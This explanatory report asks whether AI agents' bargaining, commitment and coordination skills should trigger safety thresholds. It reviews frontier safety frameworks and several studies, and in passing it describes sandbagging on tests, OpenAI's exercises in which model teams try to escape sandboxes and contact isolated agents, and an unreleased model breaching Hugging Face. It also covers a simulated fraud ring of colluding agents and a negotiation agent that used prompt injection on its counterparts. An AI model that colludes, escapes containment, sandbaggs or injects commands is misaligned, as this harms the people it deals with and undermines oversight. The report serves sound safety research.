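# Negotiation, commitment and coordination ability as triggers for AI safeguards

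## Capability thresholds and the three cooperation skills

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a new model proves able to help cause severe harm. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that require a developer to add scrutiny or safeguards. A safeguard is a restriction, monitor or review that the developer applies to a model because of a risk. The thresholds usually concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI research that a model could do by itself.

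In this report, "cooperation skills" means bargaining, making credible commitments and coordinating with others. People value these skills and economies depend on them, but they also help cartels maintain their prices and blackmailers get paid. AI systems have increasing use for them because many now work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and deal with people and other agents along the way.

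### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Developers set a capability threshold by starting from a harm and working back to a test score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes the usual steps in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Suppose the harm is a deliberate epidemic. The developer works with specialists to write a threat scenario, which describes how the harm could come about. For example, a person with no training in biology might set out to make and release a pathogen.

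The specialists then look for bottlenecks, the steps at which such a person would fail today. If hands-on laboratory work is one of them, the concern is a model that can coach a novice through a laboratory procedure. The developer then needs a test that stands in for this ability, such as a set of questions on what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, an exercise in which experts try to misuse the model, or a controlled trial that compares novices with and without the model.

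A test needs a threshold, which is often based on the performance of human experts. As long as a novice using the model performs well below a specialist with a doctorate, the developer can assume that the bottleneck remains. Once the model exceeds the threshold, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards, while others call for a second assessment, this time of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

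The weakest part of a capability threshold is the level at which it is set. According to the Frontier Model Forum, deciding what test performance would show a real lowering of the barrier to harm is among the hardest steps. Test scores can also understate a model's ability, because the model may refuse the questions or deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging). Testers therefore often use a version trained to refuse less. Users find better ways of prompting a model after its release, so a reassuring score may be out of date within months. The specialists may also have chosen the wrong bottleneck to test.

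Another limit is that tests of bottlenecks typically examine one model alone. The Forum gives the example of a malicious user who could combine two models, one good at ideas but poor at carrying them out and the other the reverse, to get past an obstacle that neither could overcome alone. This limit is marginal in biology but central to testing bargaining, because a bargaining test needs a counterpart and the score will depend on who the counterpart is.

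### Other things to set a limit on

Developers can base thresholds on compute or risk instead of ability, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) briefly describes both alternatives. A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training a model. It is easy to measure, and more computation has so far tended to mean more ability. But small models can turn out to be dangerous and large ones harmless, so the Forum recommends using compute as a first filter at most. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have decades of data on how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable data for advanced AI.

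With an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts with an outcome it considers intolerable and scenarios in which someone could misuse a model to cause it. The developer then assesses whether the model could *uniquely* enable one of those scenarios. Meta took this approach in its February 2025 framework.

If the feared harm is price-fixing, the three thresholds would cover different sets of models. A compute threshold would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, whatever it can do. A capability threshold would cover a model that coordinates with other agents as well as, for instance, a practised human team does. An outcome-based threshold would cover a model only if it could hold together a cartel that would collapse without the model.

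Capability thresholds have become the most common kind of threshold. The Forum explains that they are a compromise, because they are closer to the risk than a count of computations and easier to measure than the risk itself. However, a developer who relies on them alone may miss how people will use the system after its release.

### Bargaining, commitment, coordination

Bargaining skill is the ability to reach agreements and to gain from them. Someone selling a used bicycle, for example, has to find a price that the buyer will accept and that is also good for the seller. These two goals can conflict, because insisting on a high price earns the seller more if the bicycle sells but makes a sale less likely.

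Commitment skill is the ability to bind oneself to a future action in a way that others believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says a party is committed when going back on its word would be impossible or carry a penalty, and that the commitment is credible when others expect the party to follow through. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example. A driver blocks the street while waiting for a parked car to pull out. He would gladly let the cars behind him pass if he could be sure that none of them would take the space, but they have no way to assure him, so everyone waits.

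Coordination skill is the ability to align actions with other agents, with or without explicit messages. Two friends coordinate by talking when they compare calendars to find a free evening, while drivers coordinate without talking when they all keep to the same side of the road. Hammond and colleagues note that either side works as long as everyone uses the same one.

In practice, negotiation, commitment and coordination are often needed together. Two people who agree on a price for a bicycle complete the sale only if the buyer trusts the seller to hold it until Saturday and both turn up at the same corner. Dafoe and colleagues divide the subject differently, into understanding others, communicating, committing, and institutions such as norms, courts and voting rules. In their scheme, understanding and communication contribute to all three skills, while institutions are mostly part of an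 agent's environment.

Agents already trade on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's Claude models bought and sold on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office for one week. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 people took part, each with a budget of $100, and that Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, with no human input at any step. The project shows that software can handle a sale from listing to agreement, but because the participants were colleagues trading small sums, it provides little evidence of how such agents would fare among strangers trading larger ones.

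Contracts and teams raise the demand for commitment and coordination. An owner who delegates purchases to an agent needs counterparties to believe the agent's promises. Owners may also split a large job among several agents, because the parts must run at the same time or because one agent might fail, and those agents must then fit their work together. Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents that do exactly what their owners want can end up in conflict, because the owners may want different things. They note that developers nonetheless build and test these systems in isolation.

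### What an agent can do, tends to do and is allowed to do

A test of skill measures capability, which is what a system can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to bluff but rarely do it, or bluff constantly without fooling anyone. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in this area, draws this distinction in its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*.

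What a system can do also depends on its affordances, the actions its setting allows, such as spending money, signing contracts or messaging other agents. The Claude agents in the office market could search listings, make offers and conclude sales. The same model in a chat window with no budget and no one to write to would have the same bargaining skill but could not buy anything. Developers can change affordances much faster than they can change skill, which makes affordances a natural place to apply safeguards.

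Cooperation skills are also dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that this is true of many of the capabilities it wants researchers to study, and says it is especially keen to fund measures that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. There is a separate dispute over whether being dual-use defeats the idea of a threshold for these skills.

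### A little game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, each player's options, and payoffs, which are numbers that express how much each player values each outcome. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

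| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and so does Column. So both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Talking it over first does not help, because each would gain by breaking an unenforced promise.

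Commitment does help if it is the right kind. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, Column cooperates. Column then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this works because the commitment is conditional. If Row had committed to cooperate whatever Column did, Column would have defected, taken 5 and left Row with nothing.

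In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If Row and Column could sign an enforceable contract before they play, their disagreement point would be 1, 1, and a contract to cooperate would give each of them 2 more. For the bicycle, suppose the seller would rather keep it than take less than $60, and the buyer can get a similar one in a shop for $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and there is $40 of gain to divide. At $90, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10. If a neighbour then offers the seller $80, her disagreement point improves, and the first buyer has to pay at least that much.

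Usually, neither side knows the other's disagreement point. A seller who holds out for $95 stands to gain more but is more likely to lose the sale. Hammond and colleagues stress that deals that would have benefited both parties can collapse for this reason, and that more capable AI may not fix the problem by default, because it comes from the incentives rather than a lack of ability.

The payoff table shows only the players' gains and losses. Suppose Row and Column are the only two bakeries in a town, and "cooperate" means keeping the price of bread high. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is then collusion, which is cooperation between agents, usually secret, at the expense of someone outside the agreement. An agreement's third-party effect is the gain or loss it causes people outside it, which here is the customers' loss. If the payoffs are sums of money, the bakeries gain 4 between them, and the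 town as a whole is worse off if the customers lose more than 4.

Row and Column could instead be two fishing crews on one lake, with "cooperate" meaning a modest catch. The payoffs are the same as before, but this time the agreement keeps the lake stocked for the other people who fish there. An agent that reliably gets its partner to the 3, 3 outcome would get the same score in both cases. Should a high score on bargaining, commitment or coordination skill trigger safeguards?

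## What has been proposed, and one laboratory's test that set no threshold

Several organisations have proposed measuring how AI agents cooperate. This is a much smaller step than proposing a trigger, because researchers can publish a score without anyone having to choose and defend a threshold or act on the result.

### Proposals to measure

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues make recommendations on evaluation and governance. For evaluation, they recommend testing how well models cooperate and what biases and weaknesses they show when interacting. They also want tests of whether dangerous abilities, such as manipulation, collusion and overriding safeguards, appear or grow when several models work together. They call for open-ended simulations too, and for studies of how closely these match what happens after deployment. Setting a threshold would depend on those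 studies, because a score from an unrealistic simulation would give a developer little reason to act.

On governance, Hammond and colleagues ask who should bear moral and legal responsibility when no single AI system caused a harm, and what regulators can learn from settings such as financial markets. A stock exchange that halts trading after a sharp fall is using a trigger, but one based on market movements rather than traders' skill. Hammond and colleagues do not name a level of skill at which a developer would have to add safeguards.

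The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals is narrower. The foundation is a funder, so it cannot oblige a developer to do anything, and it offers to pay for measurement. It prefers measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses, which an ordinary skill test cannot do. The two bakeries and the two fishing crews, for example, had identical payoffs. To give an agent different marks for reaching 3, 3 in the two cases, a tester would have to score the effects on the bakeries' customers and on the other people who fish the lake. Such a measure would be a better basis for a threshold than raw skill, but someone would still have to choose the level and decide what should happen when an agent reaches it.

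The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has more force. Signing it is voluntary but helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix on safety and security lists sources of systemic risk for signatories to consider, and separates capabilities from propensities. The listed capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-term planning and the ability to manipulate or deceive, but not bargaining, commitment or coordination. The appendix lists collusion with other AI systems as a propensity, along with miscoordination and conflict.

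That placement matters because signatories must define their risk tiers by capabilities, while adding propensities is optional. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Collusion is not among them. A signatory could treat collusion as something that makes loss of control more likely and include it in a tier, but the Code does not require a threshold for coordination skill.

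### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company's practices fit the Code and other legal requirements. When introducing it, OpenAI names the same four areas as the Code. The company's own thresholds are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability in a category if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* itself bars OpenAI from deploying a model with High capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

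OpenAI also listed five research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. It was still developing threat scenarios and tests for these. None of the eight categories is bargaining, commitment or coordination. Persuasion is probably the skill closest to bargaining, and OpenAI handles it outside the framework, through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

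Cooperation skills might have trouble meeting the company's criteria for tracking a capability, which require the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Cartels and blackmail existed long before AI, so a sceptic could deny that the risk is new. A cartel also does its damage over months or years, and a court can order it to stop. Bargaining ability is hard to measure as well, because a score depends on the counterpart. The harm most likely to meet the criteria would be one that many agents cause together, faster than anyone can intervene.

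OpenAI may yet change the categories. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

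OpenAI was still using the three tracked categories in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, the document of test results released with them. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, and at High for self-improvement and for biology and chemistry. The company therefore has working triggers for three kinds of ability but has published none for cooperation skills.

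### OpenAI's tests of how agents deal with other agents

One evaluation in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* tests for unauthorised coordination, meaning whether an agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. It measures propensity rather than ability, so a model would get a perfect mark if it could coordinate very well but declined every such request, or if it was too clumsy to carry the requests out. OpenAI weighs results like these alongside observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing, but attaches no fixed score to them.

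The company's own findings show how hard it would be to set a fixed score. Models can often tell that they are being tested, and those most prone to reason about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Still, models with better test scores tended to do better in real use too. Testers can therefore trust a ranking of models more than the scores themselves, but a ranking alone is not enough to set a threshold.

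OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes something closer to a test of coordination skill. OpenAI trains and tests new models in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. It then assigns teams of its strongest models to break out. They try to get onto the live internet, escape security boundaries, and communicate with agents that OpenAI means to keep apart from them.

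OpenAI describes the exercise as a check on whether its containment holds, although getting a message to another agent through a system built to prevent it surely takes skill. If a team of models gets a message through, the natural response is to fix the weakness it used. To set a coordination threshold, a developer would instead have to leave the barriers as they are, record how often each new model gets past them, and decide in advance what success rate calls for more safeguards.

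### Thresholds on general capability

OpenAI did propose new thresholds on 30 November, though not for any particular skill. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published that day, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggest two principles for industry-wide standards. The first is a limit, which could move over time, on how far AI exceeds human intelligence. The second is that developers should go past successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

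As a measure of general capability they favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options each time. Lower is better, and perfect prediction gives 1.

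At the first threshold, the main criterion for going further would be monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He had called on developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require. Altman and Brockman give no perplexity figure for the first threshold, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

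This proposal includes a trigger as well as a measurement, because a developer could not proceed until it had met the criterion. Altman and Brockman do not mention bargaining, commitment or coordination. Their thresholds could still cover those skills indirectly if models that predict text better also get better at dealing with other agents. In that case nobody would need a separate test of coordination. An experiment in Shanghai offers some evidence on whether general ability reliably predicts what a group of agents will do.

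### A simulated fraud ring

In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested leading models for seven kinds of risk. A later edition of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists them as cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion.

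For the collusion test, the researchers counted secret collaboration between AI agents as collusion only if it got around the rules or aims of a system's designer. The agents might collude explicitly, by sending messages, or tacitly, by observing and imitating one another. The researchers chose fraud as the task because groups commit much of the fraud on social platforms.

They built a simulated social network from two existing tools. OASIS simulates social media at large scale, with language models as the users. MultiAgent4Collusion adds agents that share what they observe and reflect together on how their efforts went. Neither tool allowed private conversation, so the researchers added direct messages. A malicious agent could reread its private chats with accomplices before acting and message them for advice or help while acting.

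In most frauds, a malicious agent was meant to post a lure in public, draw a victim into a private chat, build trust over several messages, and then persuade the victim to transfer simulated money. Accomplices could help in the comments or by direct message.

Each run of the main experiment had 100 benign agents and 10 malicious ones. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, played all the benign agents, and the model under test played the malicious ones. The researchers took 28 fraud scenarios from a published taxonomy and generated five posts for each, 140 in all. The malicious agents had to follow the platform's rules. They had no privileged access, could not tamper with other agents' instructions, and could not act often enough to be spotted at once.

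The researchers calculated two fraud rates:

conversation rate = private conversations that ended in fraud ÷ all private conversations between malicious and benign agents

population rate = benign agents defrauded ÷ all benign agents

The conversation rate and the population rate can differ a great deal. A ring that opens only five private conversations and succeeds in four, each with a different victim, has a conversation rate of 80% but a population rate of 4%.

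| Model playing the fraudsters | Population rate | Conversation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 10% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 11% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
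| Llama-3.1-405B | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 differed greatly from the other models. In one of its frauds, a lead agent directed accomplices to pose as relatives or authorities to make a post look credible and hurry the victim. The accomplices made their own suggestions, messaged the victim privately, and gauged the victim's trust. Although the instructions asked only for text, some of the stronger models also used other skills, and DeepSeek-R1's agents produced a phishing website.

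The Llama models started private conversations, but none led to a payment. Their few victims sent money directly in response to a public post, so Llama-3.1-405B defrauded 4% of the population with a conversation rate of zero.

### How much of this is coordination?

The study's most useful test for a coordination threshold used DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers stopped the ten malicious agents from sharing information or planning together, the population rate fell from 41% to 17%, and the conversation rate from 60.2% to 35%. By this estimate, working together added 24 victims per hundred benign agents. DeepSeek-R1's agents working separately defrauded as many benign agents as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agents did when they could cooperate.

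That 24-point difference is closer to a measure of coordination than the 41% is, because the 41% also reflects how persuasive each fraudster was alone. But the researchers made this comparison for only one model, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 17% could come from fairly persuasive fraudsters who gained nothing from each other's help, or from unpersuasive ones who coordinated well.

The figures are also rather noisy. DeepSeek-V3 had a population rate of 11% in the main results, but in a separate experiment with the same numbers of agents, its rate was 13% after 50 steps and 18% after 100. Given that variation, the gap between 4% for GPT-4o and 6% for o4-mini means very little. Some of the conversation rates probably come from small samples. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 76.5%, the highest, is what 13 successes in 17 conversations would produce.

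That separate experiment also included a network ten times larger, with 100 malicious and 1,000 benign agents. Its population rate was 7.4% after 50 steps and 16.5% after 100, so the larger ring started more slowly but almost caught up with the smaller one. Run length therefore affects the score a good deal, and anyone setting a threshold would have to fix the number of steps in advance.

The researchers conclude that collusive risk rises with general capability. Their results support this at the low end, where the weaker models could hardly complete a fraud in private. Among the stronger models, general capability is a poor guide to this risk. They describe DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as comparable on standard benchmarks, yet these models defrauded 41%, 17% and 5% of the benign agents, respectively. A threshold on general capability, such as the one OpenAI has in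 mind, would place all three at roughly the same level.

Much of that spread may reflect differences in willingness. DeepSeek-R1 showed a marked inclination to carry out the task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to post a lure or join a scam if the harmful intent was obvious. A low rate can therefore come from a model that lacks the skill or from one that has it but refuses to use it. The researchers gave the malicious agents a harmful goal from the start, so the test shows what models do when told to commit fraud and provides little evidence about whether they would commit it unprompted.

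For some purposes, a developer wants a result that mixes skill with willingness. A platform that hosts a model as released, for example, cares how much fraud the model will commit, whatever the reason. A capability threshold needs a measure of skill alone, because users may find a way around refusals, and anyone with a copy of an openly released model can train them away. To isolate skill, testers could use versions trained to refuse less, as they do in biology. They could also keep the same network but give its ten agents a harmless goal, such as raising money for a real charity, and see how much the ability to plan together adds.

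The choice of benign agents also limits the conclusions. Every victim was the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B. This makes the comparison between fraudsters fairer, but the rates depend on how easily that model is deceived, so DeepSeek-R1's 41% is not an estimate of how many people it could defraud.

### Why the laboratory set no threshold

The laboratory sorted models into zones for most of the seven areas. Models in the yellow zone need closer monitoring and controlled deployment, while crossing a red line would mean an unacceptable risk. The laboratory decided not to assess a risk threshold for collusion. The researchers say that the threat comes from a combination of elements, including people and society, and that a threshold on model capabilities could not represent all of it.

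The researchers did propose a warning threshold for self-replication. They tested models that ran a computing cluster under heavy load and could make copies of themselves. In every run, Qwen-2.5-72B made far more copies than it needed, which Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The researchers proposed that a safety score below 0.4 should trigger an early warning and lead to safeguards before deployment. They left the red line for self-replication to be decided using larger simulations and the judgement of engineers and security specialists.

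The 0.4 applies to a safety score, which reflects how models behaved in the test as well as what they could do. The researchers stress that capability alone did not determine the risk of self-replication. They could have scored collusion in a similar way, as 1 minus the population rate, which would give DeepSeek-R1 0.59 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.83. The laboratory could not simply have reused the figure of 0.4, because the two scores measure different things, but it could have picked another.

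Their reason for declining is good but limited. Real platforms have identity checks, payment delays and moderators, and the simulation left out much of this. If a bank held suspicious transfers for a day, fraud would presumably fall without any change in the model. A numerical estimate of collusion risk would therefore have to account for the platform and its users too.

The same reasoning applies less well to an early warning, which only tells a developer to look more closely. Persuasion also depends on the people being persuaded and the society around them, yet the laboratory put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion. The test's noisy results and its failure to separate skill from willingness seem stronger reasons not to set a warning line. On the published figures, DeepSeek-V3 would have crossed a line set at 15% of the population in one run but not in another.

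The February 2026 edition, by Liu and colleagues, keeps collusion in its overview of risks but reports new evaluations in only five other areas. Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but did not put them through the fraud simulation. They also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether content from the community made the agents less safe, and found that it may not. Those observations did not test how well the newer models would work together if someone asked them to commit fraud.

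## How bargaining skill creates gains, claims them and extracts them

The Shanghai laboratory's fraud rates did not separate skill from willingness. Profit, the obvious score for a bargaining agent, has a similar flaw, because a seller can raise it in three ways that affect the buyer very differently. The seller can create gains by finding a trade that is worth more to the two of them together, claim gains by getting a larger share of a fixed total, or extract gains by threatening to leave the buyer worse off if there is no deal.

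### Three ways to earn $30

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard rule for how two bargainers would divide a gain. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, define the Nash bargaining solution as the agreement that maximises the product of each side's gain over its disagreement point:

maximise (u_S − d_S) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u is what the seller (S) or the buyer (B) gets from the agreement, and d is that side's disagreement point. This is the only rule that meets all four of Nash's conditions. It wastes nothing, treats identical parties identically, gives the same answer in any units, and gives the same answer if someone removes an option the parties would not have chosen.

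The bicycle's seller wants at least $60, and its buyer will pay at most $100. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so under the rule, the price is the one that makes (p − 60)(100 − p) largest. A price of $70 gives 10 × 30 = 300, $80 gives 20 × 20 = 400, and $90 gives 30 × 10 = 300. The product is largest at $80, where each side gains $20.

Now suppose the seller learns that the buyer will be commuting after dark, and includes lights and a lock in the sale. The seller has no use for them, but they are worth $20 to the buyer, who will now pay up to $120. The joint gain rises from $40 to $60. At the new price of $90, each side gains $30.

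Suppose instead that the seller credibly threatens to do something that would cost the buyer $20 unless he buys. The buyer's disagreement point falls from 0 to −20, so the rule now maximises (p − 60)(120 − p). The price is again $90, but for the bicycle alone, so the seller gains $30 and the buyer only $10.

Hard haggling can produce the same result without a threat. Nash's rule splits the gain evenly because it assumes both parties bargain equally well, but a seller who bargains better than the buyer might well get $90.

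| What the seller does | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the gain evenly | $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Creates: adds lights and a lock | $90 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Claims: haggles harder | $90 | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Extracts: threatens a $20 loss | $90 | $30 | $10 | $40 |

The seller's profit is 30 in each of the last three rows, so a tester who recorded only profit could not tell them apart. Recording the joint gain as well would identify the seller who created value, but would not distinguish the seller who haggled from the one who made a threat.

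Unlike haggling, a large enough threat can leave a careful buyer worse off than if he had never met the seller. When the seller only haggles, the buyer can walk away rather than pay more than $100. If the threatened loss is t, and inflicting it would cost the seller nothing, the price becomes 80 + t/2, so a threat of $60 raises it to $110. The buyer loses $10 on the deal but accepts it because refusing would cost him $60. The joint gain is still $40, provided the seller never carries out the threat. Whether the buyer believes the threat depends on the seller's commitment skill.

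### Creating gains

A test can measure how much gain bargaining creates only if the joint gain can vary. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents that used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand for a product bargained with a seller over both the quantity and the total payment. The payment only divides the joint gain, but the quantity changes its size, because an order that is too small misses profitable sales.

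The agents nearly always reached agreement. Before losses from delay, they captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain on average, with the flagship models at 98.9% and the weakest tier at 91.0%. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the game-theoretic benchmark. If the gains shrink with every round, as standard bargaining theory assumes, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible total to delay. Liang and Xu treat the shrinkage as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses, which seems sensible because two programs can exchange another offer in seconds.

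More capable models were therefore better at creating gains in this setting. But the best were already about one percentage point below the maximum, so this test could not distinguish them from stronger models.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues describe a competition that scored agents separately on creating gains and claiming them. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one task, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In the others, a landlord and a tenant, or a recruiter and a job candidate, had several issues to settle, so they could create gains by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who badly needs to move in on the first of the month might accept a higher rent from a landlord who does not mind the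 date.

Two of the agents were very good at claiming value and would have looked much alike if the test had scored only own profit, but they had little else in common. One planned each negotiation at length beforehand, working out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed, and its counterparts rated the experience highly. The other, Inject+Voss, claimed more than any other agent in the competition. It used prompt injection (hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them) to get its counterparts to reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of agents.

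The wider results also show that, in negotiations that ended in a deal, agents whose instructions stressed dominance claimed more points but created less value. Agents with warmer instructions got less from each deal, but they reached more deals and earned more overall when there were several issues.

All these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition could not test whether stronger models leave weaker ones worse off. It did show that instructions alone can produce very different bargainers from one model, which makes it harder to give the model a single score for bargaining skill.

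*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, tested an earlier step, finding someone to trade with. Shopping agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked them questions and placed orders. The main score was consumer welfare, which is the total value of the orders that met all the customer's requirements, minus the total price of all orders. This score rises both when an agent creates a gain and when it claims a larger share of one. Suppose a customer values a suitable meal at $20. An agent that pays $10 for one scores 10, while an agent that pays $10 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores −10. Finding the right restaurant therefore creates a gain. An agent that pays $8 for the suitable meal scores 12, but the extra $2 comes out of the restaurant's revenue.

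Given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible consumer welfare. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues did not set strong buyers against weak sellers or report a joint gain. Their results suggest that an agent can lose much of the available gain before any bargaining starts, and a test that begins with one buyer facing one seller would not detect this.

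### Claiming a larger share

The clearest evidence that stronger models take money from weaker ones comes from negotiations over price alone. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models buy and sell 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, the lowest of which was below the wholesale cost. Because only the price was negotiable, the test measured how well models claimed gains, and the paper did not report joint gains.

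To estimate the cost of having a weak agent, the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's deals with weaker models to the deals it made with itself. Buyers using GPT-3.5 paid DeepSeek-R1 about 2% more. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, DeepSeek-R1 paid 14% less. Two small Qwen models also did worse in both roles, losing 1% to 2% as buyers and about 7% as sellers.

These percentages are of the price, and a seller's costs do not fall when it accepts a lower price, so its profit shrinks by a larger proportion. The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Their average price was around $1.4 million, so expensive property probably dominates the comparison. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by then, and the gap between two current models may be much smaller.

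A seller's total profit depends on how many sales it closes as well as how much it earns on each. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed few deals, whereas GPT-3.5 closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did well enough on both measures to earn 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. A claiming score should therefore cover all negotiations in which a deal was possible and count a failure to agree as zero.

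Anthropic found a similar advantage with real goods. It ran three more versions of the office market that produced the 186 deals, with the same participants. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

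The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Haiku 4.06 on average and deals made by Opus 4.05. A developer therefore could not rely on complaints to learn that one customer's agent was consistently out-negotiating another's.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which may mean that Opus created more gains as well as claiming more. But the number of deals is a poor measure of joint gain. One agent, for example, bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic's headline results (prices, deals and satisfaction) don't measure joint gain directly. A rough estimate would be the most a buyer was willing to pay minus the least the seller would accept, and Anthropic's interviews with participants covered both kinds of price.

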